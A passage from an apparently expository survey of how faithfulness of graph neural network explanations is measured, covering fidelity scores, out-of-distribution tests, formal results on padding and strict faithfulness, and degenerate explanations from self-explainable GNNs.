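With $n=1{,}000$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, an explanation of 100 elements loses 50. An explanation of 500 loses 100 instead of 250 because of the limit. A similar limit applies to removals from the complement. Zheng and colleagues, some of whom also worked on robust fidelity, added the limit because half of a very large explanation is still a large part of the input.

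Zheng and colleagues found that F-Fidelity recovered the correct ranking of explainers better than earlier scores on images, time series and text. They knew the correct ranking because they had made the worse explainers by randomly damaging a good one, so this test has the same weakness as the test of robust fidelity. The method also needs some care on small graphs, because they round the number of removed elements down. With $\alpha=0.1$, any explanation with fewer than ten edges would lose no edges and score zero.

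The fine-tuned copy is still a different model, although random removals make it less likely to adapt to a particular explainer. Developers can avoid this problem by training with random removals before they use the model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this for text by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model, on inputs with randomly masked words. The evaluator then tests the same model that produces the predictions, and performance didn't fall on any of 16 datasets. The equivalent for graphs would be to drop random edges during training, but this only helps people who can still choose how to train their model.

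Random dropping may also prepare a model for the wrong kind of change. According to *RAW-Explainer*, explanations in knowledge graphs usually cluster around a few entities, whereas uniform dropping thins out the whole graph. A model could learn to handle uniform thinning without ever being trained on graphs with changes concentrated around a few entities.

The builder of a synthetic dataset can include training graphs that are damaged in the same way an evaluator will damage them. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* uses two datasets in which the positive graphs contain triangles or pentagons. Each negative graph is a positive graph with one edge deleted from every motif. The training set therefore contains many broken triangles, so when an evaluator breaks one, the altered graph resembles graphs the model was trained on.

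### Changing everything outside the explanation

If an explanation contains what the model relied on, changes to the rest of the graph shouldn't affect the prediction much. Fang and colleagues base their score, OAR (OOD-resistant adversarial robustness), on this idea. They first considered searching for the smallest change outside the explanation that would reverse the prediction, as an adversarial attack would. But there may be no such change if the explanation is good, and finding the smallest one is difficult anyway. They therefore average over random changes:

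1. Fix the explanation subgraph, and randomly add and delete edges elsewhere to make many altered graphs.
2. Run the model on each altered graph $G'$.
3. Give each graph a weight $w(G')$ according to how well an autoencoder trained on the original dataset can reconstruct it. Graphs that look unusual to the autoencoder get low weights.
4. Compare the weighted average of the outputs, for the originally predicted class $c$, with the original output:

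$$\frac{\sum_{G'}w(G')\,f(G')_c}{\sum_{G'}w(G')}\quad\text{against}\quad f(G)_c$$

The closer the two are, the better the explanation.

Giving unfamiliar graphs low weights can also hide evidence that an explanation is incomplete. Suppose the model's original output for nitrobenzene is 0.9, and an explanation marks only the nitro group. One altered copy has lost a hydrogen and gets an output of 0.88 and a weight of 0.9. Another has a broken ring and gets an output of 0.3 and a weight of 0.1. The weighted average is 0.82, fairly close to the original, while the ordinary average is 0.59. The weighting corrects the score if the output fell only because the broken ring was unfamiliar, but if the model relied on the ring, the weighting hides the fact that the explanation left it out. In their case studies, Fang and colleagues find that molecules with broken carbon rings do get low weights.

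They ranked six explainers on each of four datasets by OAR and by recall, the share of annotated edges that an explanation contains. Of the 15 pairs of explainers per dataset, OAR put 14 or 15 in the same order as recall, while a standard removal test did so for 5 to 11. Because recall depends on annotated answers, this shows only that OAR agrees with plausibility.

OAR also relies partly on a second opaque model, the autoencoder, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend a simpler version, SimOAR, which has no autoencoder and just limits the number of changed edges. SimOAR ordered 12 to 14 of the 15 pairs the same way recall did. On MUTAG, it took 0.96 milliseconds per graph, compared with 1.78 for OAR and 0.13 for the removal test. Without the weights, SimOAR is very similar to the robust version of Fid-, and keeping the changes small limits what it can detect in the same way.

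Some researchers instead use a generative model to build a complete new graph around the explanation. Fang and colleagues object that this model may itself add the real cause of the prediction. They say that in the Mutagenicity dataset, molecules with chlorine always also contain an amino group. A generative model that has learned this pattern would add an amino group to a fragment containing chlorine, and the chlorine would then appear to cause the "mutagenic" prediction.

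Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2023), in *Zorro*, leave all the edges in place and change only the node features. Their score is called RDT-Fidelity, after rate-distortion theory, which studies how much a message can be compressed before the receiver can no longer reconstruct it well enough. An explanation here is a set of nodes and a set of features. The evaluator keeps the values of the selected features at the selected nodes, and replaces every other value with one drawn at random from the values that the same feature takes in the dataset:

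$$Y_S=X\odot M+Z\odot(1-M)$$

$$\text{RDT-Fidelity}(S)=P\big(\hat y(Y_S)=\hat y(X)\big)$$

$X$ holds the original features, $Z$ holds the random replacements, and $M$ is 1 for the values to keep and 0 for the rest. The score is the share of random replacements that leave the predicted class unchanged. Funke and colleagues used 100 random replacements per score.

They chose random values because setting features to zero can favour a particular answer. In their example, a model predicts class 1 if the features of four nodes add up to at least zero. An explanation that selects nothing sets all four features to zero, so the model still predicts class 1. The empty explanation passes, even though other values could easily change the prediction. In real citation networks, a completely blank input kept the original class for 11% to 50% of nodes, depending on the dataset and model.

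RDT-Fidelity leaves edges unchanged, so it never breaks a ring or isolates an atom, but it also can't test whether an edge matters. It draws replacement values from the data separately for each feature, which can produce strange combinations. Suppose a molecule's node features consist of four yes-or-no entries, for carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. If the replacements come from the atoms of nitrobenzene, only about 45% of the new nodes would have exactly one "yes". The rest would represent no element or several at once. This matters less for the citation networks that Funke and colleagues tested, where a feature often records whether a paper contains a certain word.

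### Judging an explanation by how well a new model generalises

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proposes using out-of-distribution data to test explanations. It assumes that the real cause of a label should go on predicting it when other things change. If a certain group makes a molecule toxic, for example, it should do so in heavy molecules as well as light ones. A model that relies on this group should therefore predict more accurately on unfamiliar molecules. These molecules are complete and valid, unlike the fragments in a fidelity test, and differ from the training data only in properties such as weight.

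The method first combines an explainer's results into one representative pattern, the connected subgraph that appears most often, and marks every node that matches it. It then trains a new model with a penalty for being sensitive to the unmarked nodes. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the relative improvement over a model trained without this guidance:

$$\text{EGS}=\frac{\text{Perf}_{\text{guided}}-\text{Perf}_{\text{base}}}{\text{Perf}_{\text{base}}}\times 100\%$$

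Performance here is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, on graphs outside the training range. If the base model scores 0.70 and the guided one 0.77, the EGS is 10%.

For each property, the researchers divided the graphs into four groups, such as four ranges of molecular weight. They trained on one group and tested on the other three. They trained 11,200 models across two synthetic and two molecular datasets, four architectures and eight explainers. In the main results for GATs, guidance from the annotated causes gave a positive score in every case, from 0.01% to 10.58%. This supports the idea behind the score, although the reported EGS is always the largest of the three results. If guidance had no effect and the three results were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the largest would still be positive seven times out of eight.

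Many explainers scored exactly zero on the triangle dataset, but that score is a poor measure of their explanations. Their representative patterns had shrunk to a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in these graphs. Every node therefore matched the pattern, so the penalty had no effect and the "guided" model was the same as the ordinary one. In molecules, a short path can still be distinctive because the atoms differ.

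The score also depends on the model that receives the guidance, so the same explanation could score well with one architecture and badly with another. For molecules labelled by whether they contain fluoride and carbonyl groups, GINs had a negative EGS on two of the four weight ranges even when guided by the annotated causes. The researchers suggest that the annotations may have been incomplete, or that the guidance may have conflicted with how a GIN processes a graph.

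EGS avoids broken graphs, but it does not measure faithfulness. It tests whether a pattern helps a new model find the real cause of a label, regardless of what the original model relied on. Suppose a model identifies toxic molecules by a harmless chlorine atom that happens to accompany the toxic group in the training data. A faithful explanation would mark the chlorine. A new model trained to focus on chlorine would probably do badly on molecules where the two no longer occur together, so the explanation would get a low score even though it correctly showed the original model's mistake.

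## Why different scores rank explanations differently

Most fidelity scores for graphs compare a model's output on the original graph with its output on altered versions of it. The scores differ in which altered graphs the evaluator tries and how the evaluator measures the change in output. Azzolin and colleagues build a common template from these two choices and use it to show that scores with very similar names can give completely different results for the same explanation.

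### Two choices behind each score

Let $S$ be the explanation subgraph of a graph $G$, $C$ its complement, and $f(G)$ the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes. To measure sufficiency, the evaluator keeps $S$ intact and changes the complement. To measure necessity, the evaluator keeps $C$ intact and changes the explanation. Both scores are average changes in output:

$$\text{Suf}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_S}\big[d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)\big]\qquad \text{Nec}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_C}\big[d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)\big]$$

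The distribution $p_S$ determines which altered graphs containing $S$ the evaluator tries and how often, and $p_C$ does the same for altered graphs containing $C$. The divergence $d$ measures how far apart two outputs are. A good explanation has low Suf and high Nec.

Different choices of distribution and divergence produce the familiar scores:

| Score | What the evaluator changes | How the evaluator measures the effect |
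|---|---|---|
| Fid- | removes the whole complement | absolute change in the predicted class's probability |
| Robust Fid- | removes a random part of the complement | same |
| Unfaithfulness | sets all features outside the explanation to zero | KL divergence between the two lists of probabilities |
| Fid+ | removes the whole explanation | absolute change in the predicted class's probability |
| Robust Fid+ | removes a random part of the explanation | same |

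The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence adds up $p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$ over all classes, where $p_k$ is the original probability of class $k$ and $q_k$ the new one. If the probability of "mutagenic" falls from 0.9 to 0.8 in a two-class model, the absolute change is 0.1 but the KL divergence is only about 0.04. An unfaithfulness of 0.04 is therefore not better than a Fid- of 0.1, since both can describe the same change. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that the same value can mean different things on different scores.

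They rescale sufficiency to $e^{-\text{Suf}}$ and necessity to $1-e^{-\text{Nec}}$, so that higher is better for both, and combine the two with a harmonic mean. For the earlier nitrobenzene example, where Fid- was 0.1 and Fid+ was 0.7, this gives about 0.65, compared with a characterization score of 0.79. Because an absolute change in probability can't exceed 1, the rescaled necessity can't exceed $1-e^{-1}$, or about 0.63, even for a perfect explanation.

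The template omits some differences. It uses absolute changes, whereas Yuan and colleagues used signed ones, so their Fid- of −0.11 for SubgraphX on tweets would become at least +0.11. It also describes each test as running the model on an altered graph, which fits structural deletion. Two evaluators who agree on $d$ and the edges to remove could still get different scores from a GCN if one deletes the edges and the other suppresses their messages.

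### Perfect on one score and terrible on another

Suppose a model gives a molecule a 0.9 probability of being mutagenic if it has both a nitro group and an intact ring, and 0.1 otherwise. An explanation of nitrobenzene marks only the nitro group. An evaluator who tests sufficiency by removing only hydrogens sees no change in the output, so the explanation looks perfect. Another evaluator removes everything except the nitro group, and the probability falls by 0.8.

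Proposition 1 of Azzolin and colleagues generalises this. Depending on the model and the graph, an evaluator can move the score by as much as the divergence allows by changing the distribution of altered graphs. The proof starts with an explanation that scores perfectly under one distribution. It then puts all the probability on a single altered graph that still contains the explanation but gets a very different prediction. The proof assumes that such a graph exists, which is usually safe. A similar argument works for necessity.

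Changing the divergence usually matters less. If two divergences are both zero only when all the class probabilities stay the same, they agree about which explanations are perfectly sufficient. The change in the predicted class's probability doesn't meet this condition when there are more than two classes. If the probabilities go from 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to 0.6, 0 and 0.4, the predicted class's probability doesn't change, but the KL divergence is infinite.

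Proposition 1 shows what can happen with a badly chosen test, not how often ordinary tests disagree. For evidence on that, Azzolin and colleagues used Motif2, a synthetic dataset in which each graph has a base, such as a ladder or a wheel, and a motif that determines its class. They compared LECI, GSAT and CIGA, three models that each select a subgraph as part of making a prediction. One test of sufficiency swapped the complement for one from another graph, or removed random edges from it. The other only removed a fixed number of random edges. They ran both on familiar graphs and on graphs with a new type of base, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Higher scores are better here:

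| Graphs | Model | Swapping or removing | Removing only |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar | LECI | 81 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 |
| Familiar | GSAT | 78 ± 1 | 84 ± 2 |
| Familiar | CIGA | 65 ± 7 | 73 ± 6 |
| New base | LECI | 83 ± 6 | 88 ± 6 |
| New base | GSAT | 76 ± 2 | 79 ± 3 |
| New base | CIGA | 85 ± 9 | 86 ± 3 |

The best model on familiar graphs is LECI under one test and GSAT under the other. On graphs with a new base, the best model also changes with the test, between CIGA and LECI. But the gaps between the two leading models are only two or three points, and most are no larger than the variation between seeds, so these reversals could easily be noise. CIGA's rise from last place on familiar graphs to first on new ones is larger, at 20 points under the test that includes swapping, but that comparison changes the graphs as well as the test. Each score also reflects both a model and its own explanations,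 so the table doesn't show two explanations of the same model switching rank.

The rankings were more stable on other datasets. On Motif-Size, a related dataset, switching between the two tests changed no ranks, although moving to new graphs did. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the order was the same in all four conditions, though the scores shifted by up to 13 points. The experiments support the warning against comparing scores from different tests, but they are only weak evidence that rankings often reverse.

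### Why padding doesn't lower Fid+

An explanation is padded if it includes edges that have no effect on the prediction. The usual necessity scores don't fall as the padding grows, though one would expect them to.

Azzolin and colleagues demonstrate this with a line of nodes, $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n$, in which messages travel towards $u_1$. A one-layer GNN classifies $u_1$. With one layer, only the message from $u_2$ can reach $u_1$, so the correct explanation is the edge between them. A padded explanation might include the entire line.

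Suppose the line has ten edges, and the model's probability is 0.9 for the intact line and 0.3 when $u_1$ receives no message. Removing the correct explanation cuts $u_1$ off from $u_2$. Removing the whole line does too, and the other nine missing edges make no difference, so both explanations have a Fid+ of 0.6. Both also have a Fid- of zero, because each keeps the one edge that matters.

Robust Fid+ doesn't help, because it removes each edge of the explanation independently. If the probability of removing an edge is 0.1, the important edge disappears in 10% of draws, however many other edges the explanation includes. Both explanations get a score of 0.06. More generally, if an explanation contains $r$ relevant edges and the evaluator removes each edge with probability $\alpha$, the chance of removing at least one relevant edge is

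$$1-(1-\alpha)^r$$

The number of irrelevant edges doesn't appear in this formula. Proposition 2 states the result for Fid+, robust Fid+ and a related score called the probability of necessity.

Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing explanations only at equal sparsity, which would partly avoid the problem because the padded explanation is ten times as large as the correct one. Azzolin and colleagues instead change the score so that padding lowers it. They remove the same number $b$ of randomly chosen edges from every explanation. With $b=1$ in the line graph, the correct explanation always loses the important edge and scores 0.6, while the padded one loses it one time in ten and scores 0.06.

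If the explanation has $|S|$ edges, the chance of removing at least one relevant edge is now

$$1-\binom{|S|-r}{b}\Big/\binom{|S|}{b}$$

which falls as irrelevant edges are added. (This is Proposition 3.) For example, suppose a model of nitrobenzene relies only on the nitrogen's three bonds, and compare three explanations that all include them:

| Bonds in the explanation | Chance of hitting a relevant bond, removing each with probability 0.3 | Chance when removing exactly two |
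|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 14 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

If $b$ is a percentage of the explanation's size, larger explanations lose more edges, and padding again has little effect on the score. If it is a percentage of the graph's size, the score depends on the complement. Azzolin and colleagues give the example of an explanation with two edges, only one of which is relevant. In a graph with 10 edges, a budget of 10% removes one edge from the explanation, so the relevant edge disappears half the time. In a graph with 20 edges, the same budget removes both, so the relevant edge always disappears. They therefore set $b$ as a percentage of the *average* number of edges across the dataset.

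When GSAT's explanations on Motif2 grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, robust Fid+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while the new score fell from 54 to 34.

Some of this drop comes from the budget, which they set at 30% of the average graph. For a graph of average size, that removes all of the smaller explanation but only a third of the larger one, so a fall in the score is expected. They also ran the comparison with budgets of 3%, 5% and 10%, with LECI as well as GSAT, and on a molecular dataset. Robust Fid+ again gave larger explanations similar or higher scores, and the new score tended to penalise them, so the main result doesn't depend on the large budget.

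A fixed budget of $b$ edges can exceed the number of edges in an explanation of a small graph. A small budget can also miss duplicate evidence, as robust fidelity does. In the earlier example, where the explanation has one edge from each of two interchangeable nitro groups, the necessity score is zero with $b=1$ but 0.8 with $b=2$.

### When only the whole graph will do

The scores so far measure degrees of faithfulness. Azzolin and colleagues also consider strict faithfulness. An explanation is strictly faithful if every allowed change to it affects the output and no allowed change to its complement does. They prove that, for some GNNs, the only strictly faithful explanation contains everything the model could have used.

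The result applies to injective models, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Injectivity lets a GNN distinguish as many graphs as message passing can, which is the purpose of the GIN design. It also means that a change to any part of the input that can reach the output must change the output, if only slightly.

Suppose an explanation of nitrobenzene leaves out one carbon–hydrogen bond. An injective model's output changes when the evaluator deletes that bond, so the explanation isn't strictly sufficient. The same is true of any other missing bond, so a strictly sufficient explanation has to include the entire molecule. The whole molecule passes both tests, because nothing remains outside it to change and every change inside it affects the output.

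Proposition 4 covers two-class models when the evaluator can remove parts of the graph but not add any. It states that the only strictly faithful explanation is the whole graph in graph classification, and the neighbourhood within $L$ steps of the node in node classification with $L$ layers. Two models with different learned weights would have the same strictly faithful explanation, so it can't show anything about what either model learned.

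The result follows almost directly from the definitions, because if every part of a graph has some effect, a complete list of the parts with an effect must include everything. The effects can still differ greatly in size. Removing a hydrogen might lower the probability by 0.0001, while removing the nitro group might lower it by 0.7. A list of these numbers would be informative even though a strict yes-or-no explanation is not.

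It also doesn't apply to the accuracy forms of fidelity, where a small subgraph can have a perfect Fid- as long as the predicted class stays the same. It doesn't cover self-explainable GNNs either, which select a subgraph and then predict from it.

#### How injective are real models?

Many ordinary GNNs aren't strictly injective. Amir, Gortler and colleagues (2023) prove in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* that summing the outputs of a ReLU network over a node's neighbours can't be injective if the features can be any real numbers, however wide the network is. Smooth activations such as tanh can be injective with enough outputs. The difference may be small in practice. The researchers tested whether randomly initialised GNNs could separate 600 real graphs as well as message passing allows. ReLU models failed 17 times with one number per node but not at all with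 100, and tanh models never failed.

A model can also separate two inputs in theory while giving them almost identical outputs. *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks* (Davidson and Dym, 2024) gives a simple example. Suppose one node has neighbours with features −0.1 and 0.1, and another has neighbours with features −0.2 and 0.2. A ReLU unit computes $\max(0, x-b)$ for each neighbour and adds up the results. If $b$ is 0.5, both sums are 0, and if $b$ is −0.5, both are 1. The sums differ only if $b$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. With smooth activations the sums normally differ, but the difference can be extremely small.

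Davidson and Dym show that the worst cases get worse as sum-based models become deeper. They constructed graphs that three rounds of message passing can separate in theory, but standard sum-based GNNs failed to learn to classify them. For such graphs, strict faithfulness could depend on differences too small for a computer to represent.

Trained models can also be insensitive to large changes in node features. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started with random features and adjusted them until a GNN's first-layer activations closely matched those for the original graph. With a GIN on Cora, the resulting features had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to the originals, yet 97% of the nodes kept their predicted class. The same search over edges, using a GCN and ChebNet, produced graphs that were structurally almost identical to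 the originals, but only about 80% of the nodes kept their class.

This suggests that near-injectivity is a more reasonable assumption for edges than for features, at least in those two models. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a search over edges is harder and could have missed a match. The feature result shows that large changes in the input can leave a model's activations almost unchanged, even when its design is injective in theory. It doesn't disprove injectivity, because the activations matched only approximately.

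#### Faithful enough

Azzolin and colleagues accept that an evaluator can give up strict faithfulness and look for explanations that are "faithful enough" and smaller than the whole computation. The evaluator must then decide how much change to tolerate. Suppose that changing the hydrogens in nitrobenzene never moves the probability by more than 0.002, and that changing the hydrogens and ring together never moves it by more than 0.05. An explanation can then leave out the hydrogens at a tolerance of 0.01, and the ring as well at a tolerance of 0.1. Neither tolerance is correct in general, and a chemist who cares about small differences in risk might choose the lower one.

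### What is the explanation supposed to say?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that many of these disagreements come from differences in what people take an explanation to mean. They compare three scores. Infidelity tests whether an explanation's numbers predict the changes in output. Sufficiency, like Fid-, measures how far the output falls when only the selected features remain. Comprehensiveness, like Fid+, measures how far it falls when those features are removed.

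They construct a model with four features that outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each of three explanations assigns a number to every feature, and its two highest numbers determine the selected features:

| Explanation | Selected features | Output with only these | Output without these | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
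|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one score, and the one that exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature ranks last on the other two. Features 1 and 2 have the largest individual effects, but they produce an output of only 1 without the other features. Features 3 and 4 have small individual effects because each partly makes up for the loss of the other, but removing both lowers the output by 19.

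Like Proposition 1, this example shows only that reversals are possible. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how often scores agree. It tested 13 explanation methods on models that process documents using text, layout and images, and checked whether different scores ranked the methods in the same order. Several did. For example, a sufficiency score agreed strongly with others, including one that averages the fall in output as the highest-ranked features are removed step by step.

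Infidelity rankings showed no correlation with those of the other faithfulness scores. Saifullah and colleagues conclude that the infidelity score is unreliable, and it also did not statistically distinguish between the methods. This suggests noise, although infidelity also differs from the other scores because it depends on the size of an explanation's numbers. These results are for document models and could differ for graph models.

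#### Claims, comparisons and averages

Shanklin and colleagues describe the differences between scores by breaking each score into three parts: the altered inputs that the evaluator tries, the rule for judging the model's response to each one, and the way of combining the judgements. This account is broader than the template of Azzolin and colleagues, whose divergence compares only the model's two outputs and so can't include a change that the explanation predicted. Shanklin and colleagues' rule can include that prediction, so their account covers infidelity. It also allows combining the judgements with a correlation instead of an average, but it doesn't cover ROAR, which retrains the model.

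Shanklin and colleagues use this account to argue that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour, but a list of important features doesn't come with a precise claim to check. It could mean that the prediction depends on these features or that they are enough to produce it. A list of numbers could be predicted changes or just a ranking. Once somebody specifies the claim, an evaluator can test it, and the purpose of the explanation should guide that choice.

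Whether Fid+ is the right test of a padded explanation depends on what the marking means. If marking the whole line graph means only that the prediction depends on something in the line, the explanation is right and its high Fid+ is appropriate, but if it means that every marked edge matters, the explanation is badly wrong and Fid+ is the wrong test.

This argument doesn't make all scores equally good. A fragment outside the training data can still produce a meaningless output, even after one decides what the explanation claims. The argument also covers only scores that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, which partly explains why the scores appear to share one idea of faithfulness. Someone who thinks an explanation should match the model's internal calculation disagrees more deeply, and Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion accordingly.

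Azzolin and colleagues also recommend choosing a score according to the task. For high-stakes uses, they suggest strict tests that let the evaluator add or remove anything outside the explanation. They suggest looser tests when only small changes are likely. But they point out that if an evaluator can add new parts to a graph, there may be no strictly faithful explanation, because the additions could include a pattern that pushes the model towards another class. A strict test could therefore reject every explanation, leaving no basis for choosing between them.

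#### A denied loan

In the United States, a lender that denies someone credit must state its principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the rules don't prescribe one method for finding them. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their model scores among the applicant's factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

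The notice is meant to show applicants where they fell short of approval, so a reference profile near the approval threshold makes more sense than one far above it. The bank's procedure allows this, although its published example uses a much stronger profile.

Explanations are harder to rank when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the model's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice listing the two largest contributions would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly,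 the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty and both are present, changing just one has no effect, so neither would appear on the notice. The two cases differ in the same way as the earlier models that require both words and those that require only one. The applicant's need to find errors counts against the Shapley ranking in the first case but doesn't provide a rule that works in both.

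Azzolin and colleagues add that a bank certifying its explanations as faithful should have to disclose how it tested them. Otherwise the bank could design the test to allow only the changes that make its explanations look best, and an applicant who saw only the final score could not tell.

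## Explanations that score well without explaining

One way to avoid arguments over how to test an explanation is to build the explanation into the model. A self-explainable GNN has two parts. A selector $e$ picks a subgraph of the input, and a classifier $g$ makes the prediction from that subgraph:

$$f(G)=g(e(G))$$

The user receives the subgraph $R=e(G)$ as the explanation. GNNExplainer has to identify which edges a model relied on after the model is trained, but here the classifier receives only $R$, so many researchers expected $R$ to be faithful by construction. This argument can fail because the selector has access to the whole graph.

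### Built-in explanations under ordinary tests

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, checked this expectation on four graph-classification datasets. One of their models, GISST, learns importance scores and keeps the highest-scoring edges. The others, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, compare the input with prototypes, which are learned patterns typical of each class. For every explanation, they also scored a random subgraph of the same size. These are some of the results, using the accuracy forms of Fid- (lower is better) and Fid+ (higher is better):

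| Dataset | Model | Fid-, explanation | Fid-, random | Fid+, explanation | Fid+, random |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BBBP | PIGNN+P | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BBBP | GISST | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| BA-2Motifs | PIGNN+T | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| BA-2Motifs | PIGNN+P | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| BA-MultiShapes | PIGNN+P | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

PIGNN+P classified every BA-2Motifs graph correctly, yet removing its explanations almost never changed its predictions. The same model did well on BBBP, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence about performance on another. Some of the differences in scores may be noise, since GISST's Fid- on BBBP had a standard deviation of 0.25 over five runs.

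Christiansen and colleagues suggest that the prototype models' explanations may be faithful to the prototypes but lose that faithfulness when converted into lists of nodes and edges, because "similar to prototype 3" can't be converted exactly. This reason can't apply to GISST, which has no prototypes.

A more general reason is that the selector runs again during the test. Feeding $R$ back into the model gives $g(e(R))$, and the selector may pick something different from $R$. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this behaviour, which they call self-inconsistency, in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. The selector scores each edge from node vectors computed by message passing. Weakening or removing the surrounding edges changes those vectors and can therefore change the scores.

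Not every score changes, though. On datasets with annotated explanations, the annotated edges mostly kept their scores, and the unstable edges were mostly among the rest. Tai and colleagues' hypothesis is that the model learns a stable signal for the edges it needs, while other edges get whatever score their surroundings happen to produce. Their repair runs the selector twice and lowers the score $m$ of any edge that changed between passes by an amount $\Delta$:

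$$\tilde m=\max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\Delta)\,m\big)$$

With $\eta=1$, an edge that scored 0.8 and then 0.3 ends up at 0.4. This adjustment improved plausibility, measured as agreement with the annotations, in all 16 combinations of model and dataset in the main experiment, and required about 4–6% more computation. Its effect on Fid- was mixed. For a GAT on Mutagenicity, Fid- rose from 0.37% to 1.22%.

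Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, instead fine-tune the model until the two passes match. They justify this by arguing that a faithful explanation, one with $f(R)=f(G)$, must also be self-consistent. That doesn't follow in general, because the selector could pick a different subgraph the second time and the classifier could still return the same class. A self-consistent explanation is always faithful, though, because when the selector picks $R$ again, the classifier receives the same input as before and gives the same output. Fid- is then exactly zero, even if $R$ reveals nothing about why the selector picked it.

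### The red-blue example

In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) describe a model that fully exploits this gap. Each graph in their example contains up to 100 red nodes and up to 100 blue nodes, joined at random. The label depends only on whether the blue nodes outnumber the red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both without edges. Because these two nodes are always present, they carry no information about the label.

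Now suppose the selector counts the red and blue nodes. It passes the violet node to the classifier if blue nodes are in the majority, and the green node otherwise. The classifier predicts "blue majority" when it receives violet and "no blue majority" when it receives green, so the model is always right. But if a user asks why it predicted "no blue majority" for a graph with 30 red and 20 blue nodes, the explanation is "the green node", even though every graph with a blue majority also has a green node. Nothing in the explanation suggests that red or blue nodes matter, let alone that the model counts them.

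The colours are also interchangeable. A second model could use violet for "no blue majority" and green for "blue majority". It would make the same predictions on every graph and give the opposite explanations.

The original argument for faithfulness still holds for the classifier, which uses only the green node. But the selector has already made the decision and uses the green node only as a code to pass that decision to the classifier. Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate.

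Standard training objectives allow this solution and can even favour it. SMGNN, one of the models they study, adds a penalty to its classification error that grows with the share of nodes in the explanation. Take the graph with 30 red nodes, 20 blue, one green and one violet, and a penalty weight of 0.4, which is the value they used for this task. An explanation containing all the red nodes would cost

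$$0.4\times\frac{30}{52}\approx 0.23$$

while the green node alone costs $0.4/52$, or about 0.008. The classification error can be zero either way, so the uninformative explanation has the lower loss.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that this kind of selector and classifier reaches the lowest possible expected loss for SMGNN and four other designs, including GSAT. The proof assumes that explanations are never empty and that the selector marks each node as either fully relevant or irrelevant. It shows that the solution exists but doesn't show that training will find it. An extended version replaces the single nodes with small subgraphs, which don't need to appear in every graph.

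The pressure towards small explanations is sometimes harmless. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under idealised conditions, objectives that favour small explanations lead to the smallest subgraph on which the model still gives the same prediction. If a graph is positive because it contains a certain motif, that subgraph is the motif, and adding back the rest of the graph can't change the prediction. For other rules, the smallest subgraph can be misleading. If one model checks whether a graph has *any* edge and another checks whether *every* node has one, the smallest explanation for a triangle is a single edge in both cases, so a user couldn't use it to tell the two models apart.

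### Searching between the explanation and the full graph

To see why the usual scores miss the green node, take a graph with three red nodes, two blue, one green and one violet. The model predicts "no blue majority" and gives the green node as its explanation. The last row of the table is a new test that Azzolin and colleagues propose, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST):

| Test | What remains | Model's output | Result |
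|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Fid- | all the nodes, fewer edges | no blue majority | passes |
| Fid- | the green node | no blue majority (0 red, 0 blue) | passes |
| Fid+ | everything except the green node | undecided, 0.5 | passes |
| EST | green, violet, one red, two blue | blue majority | fails |

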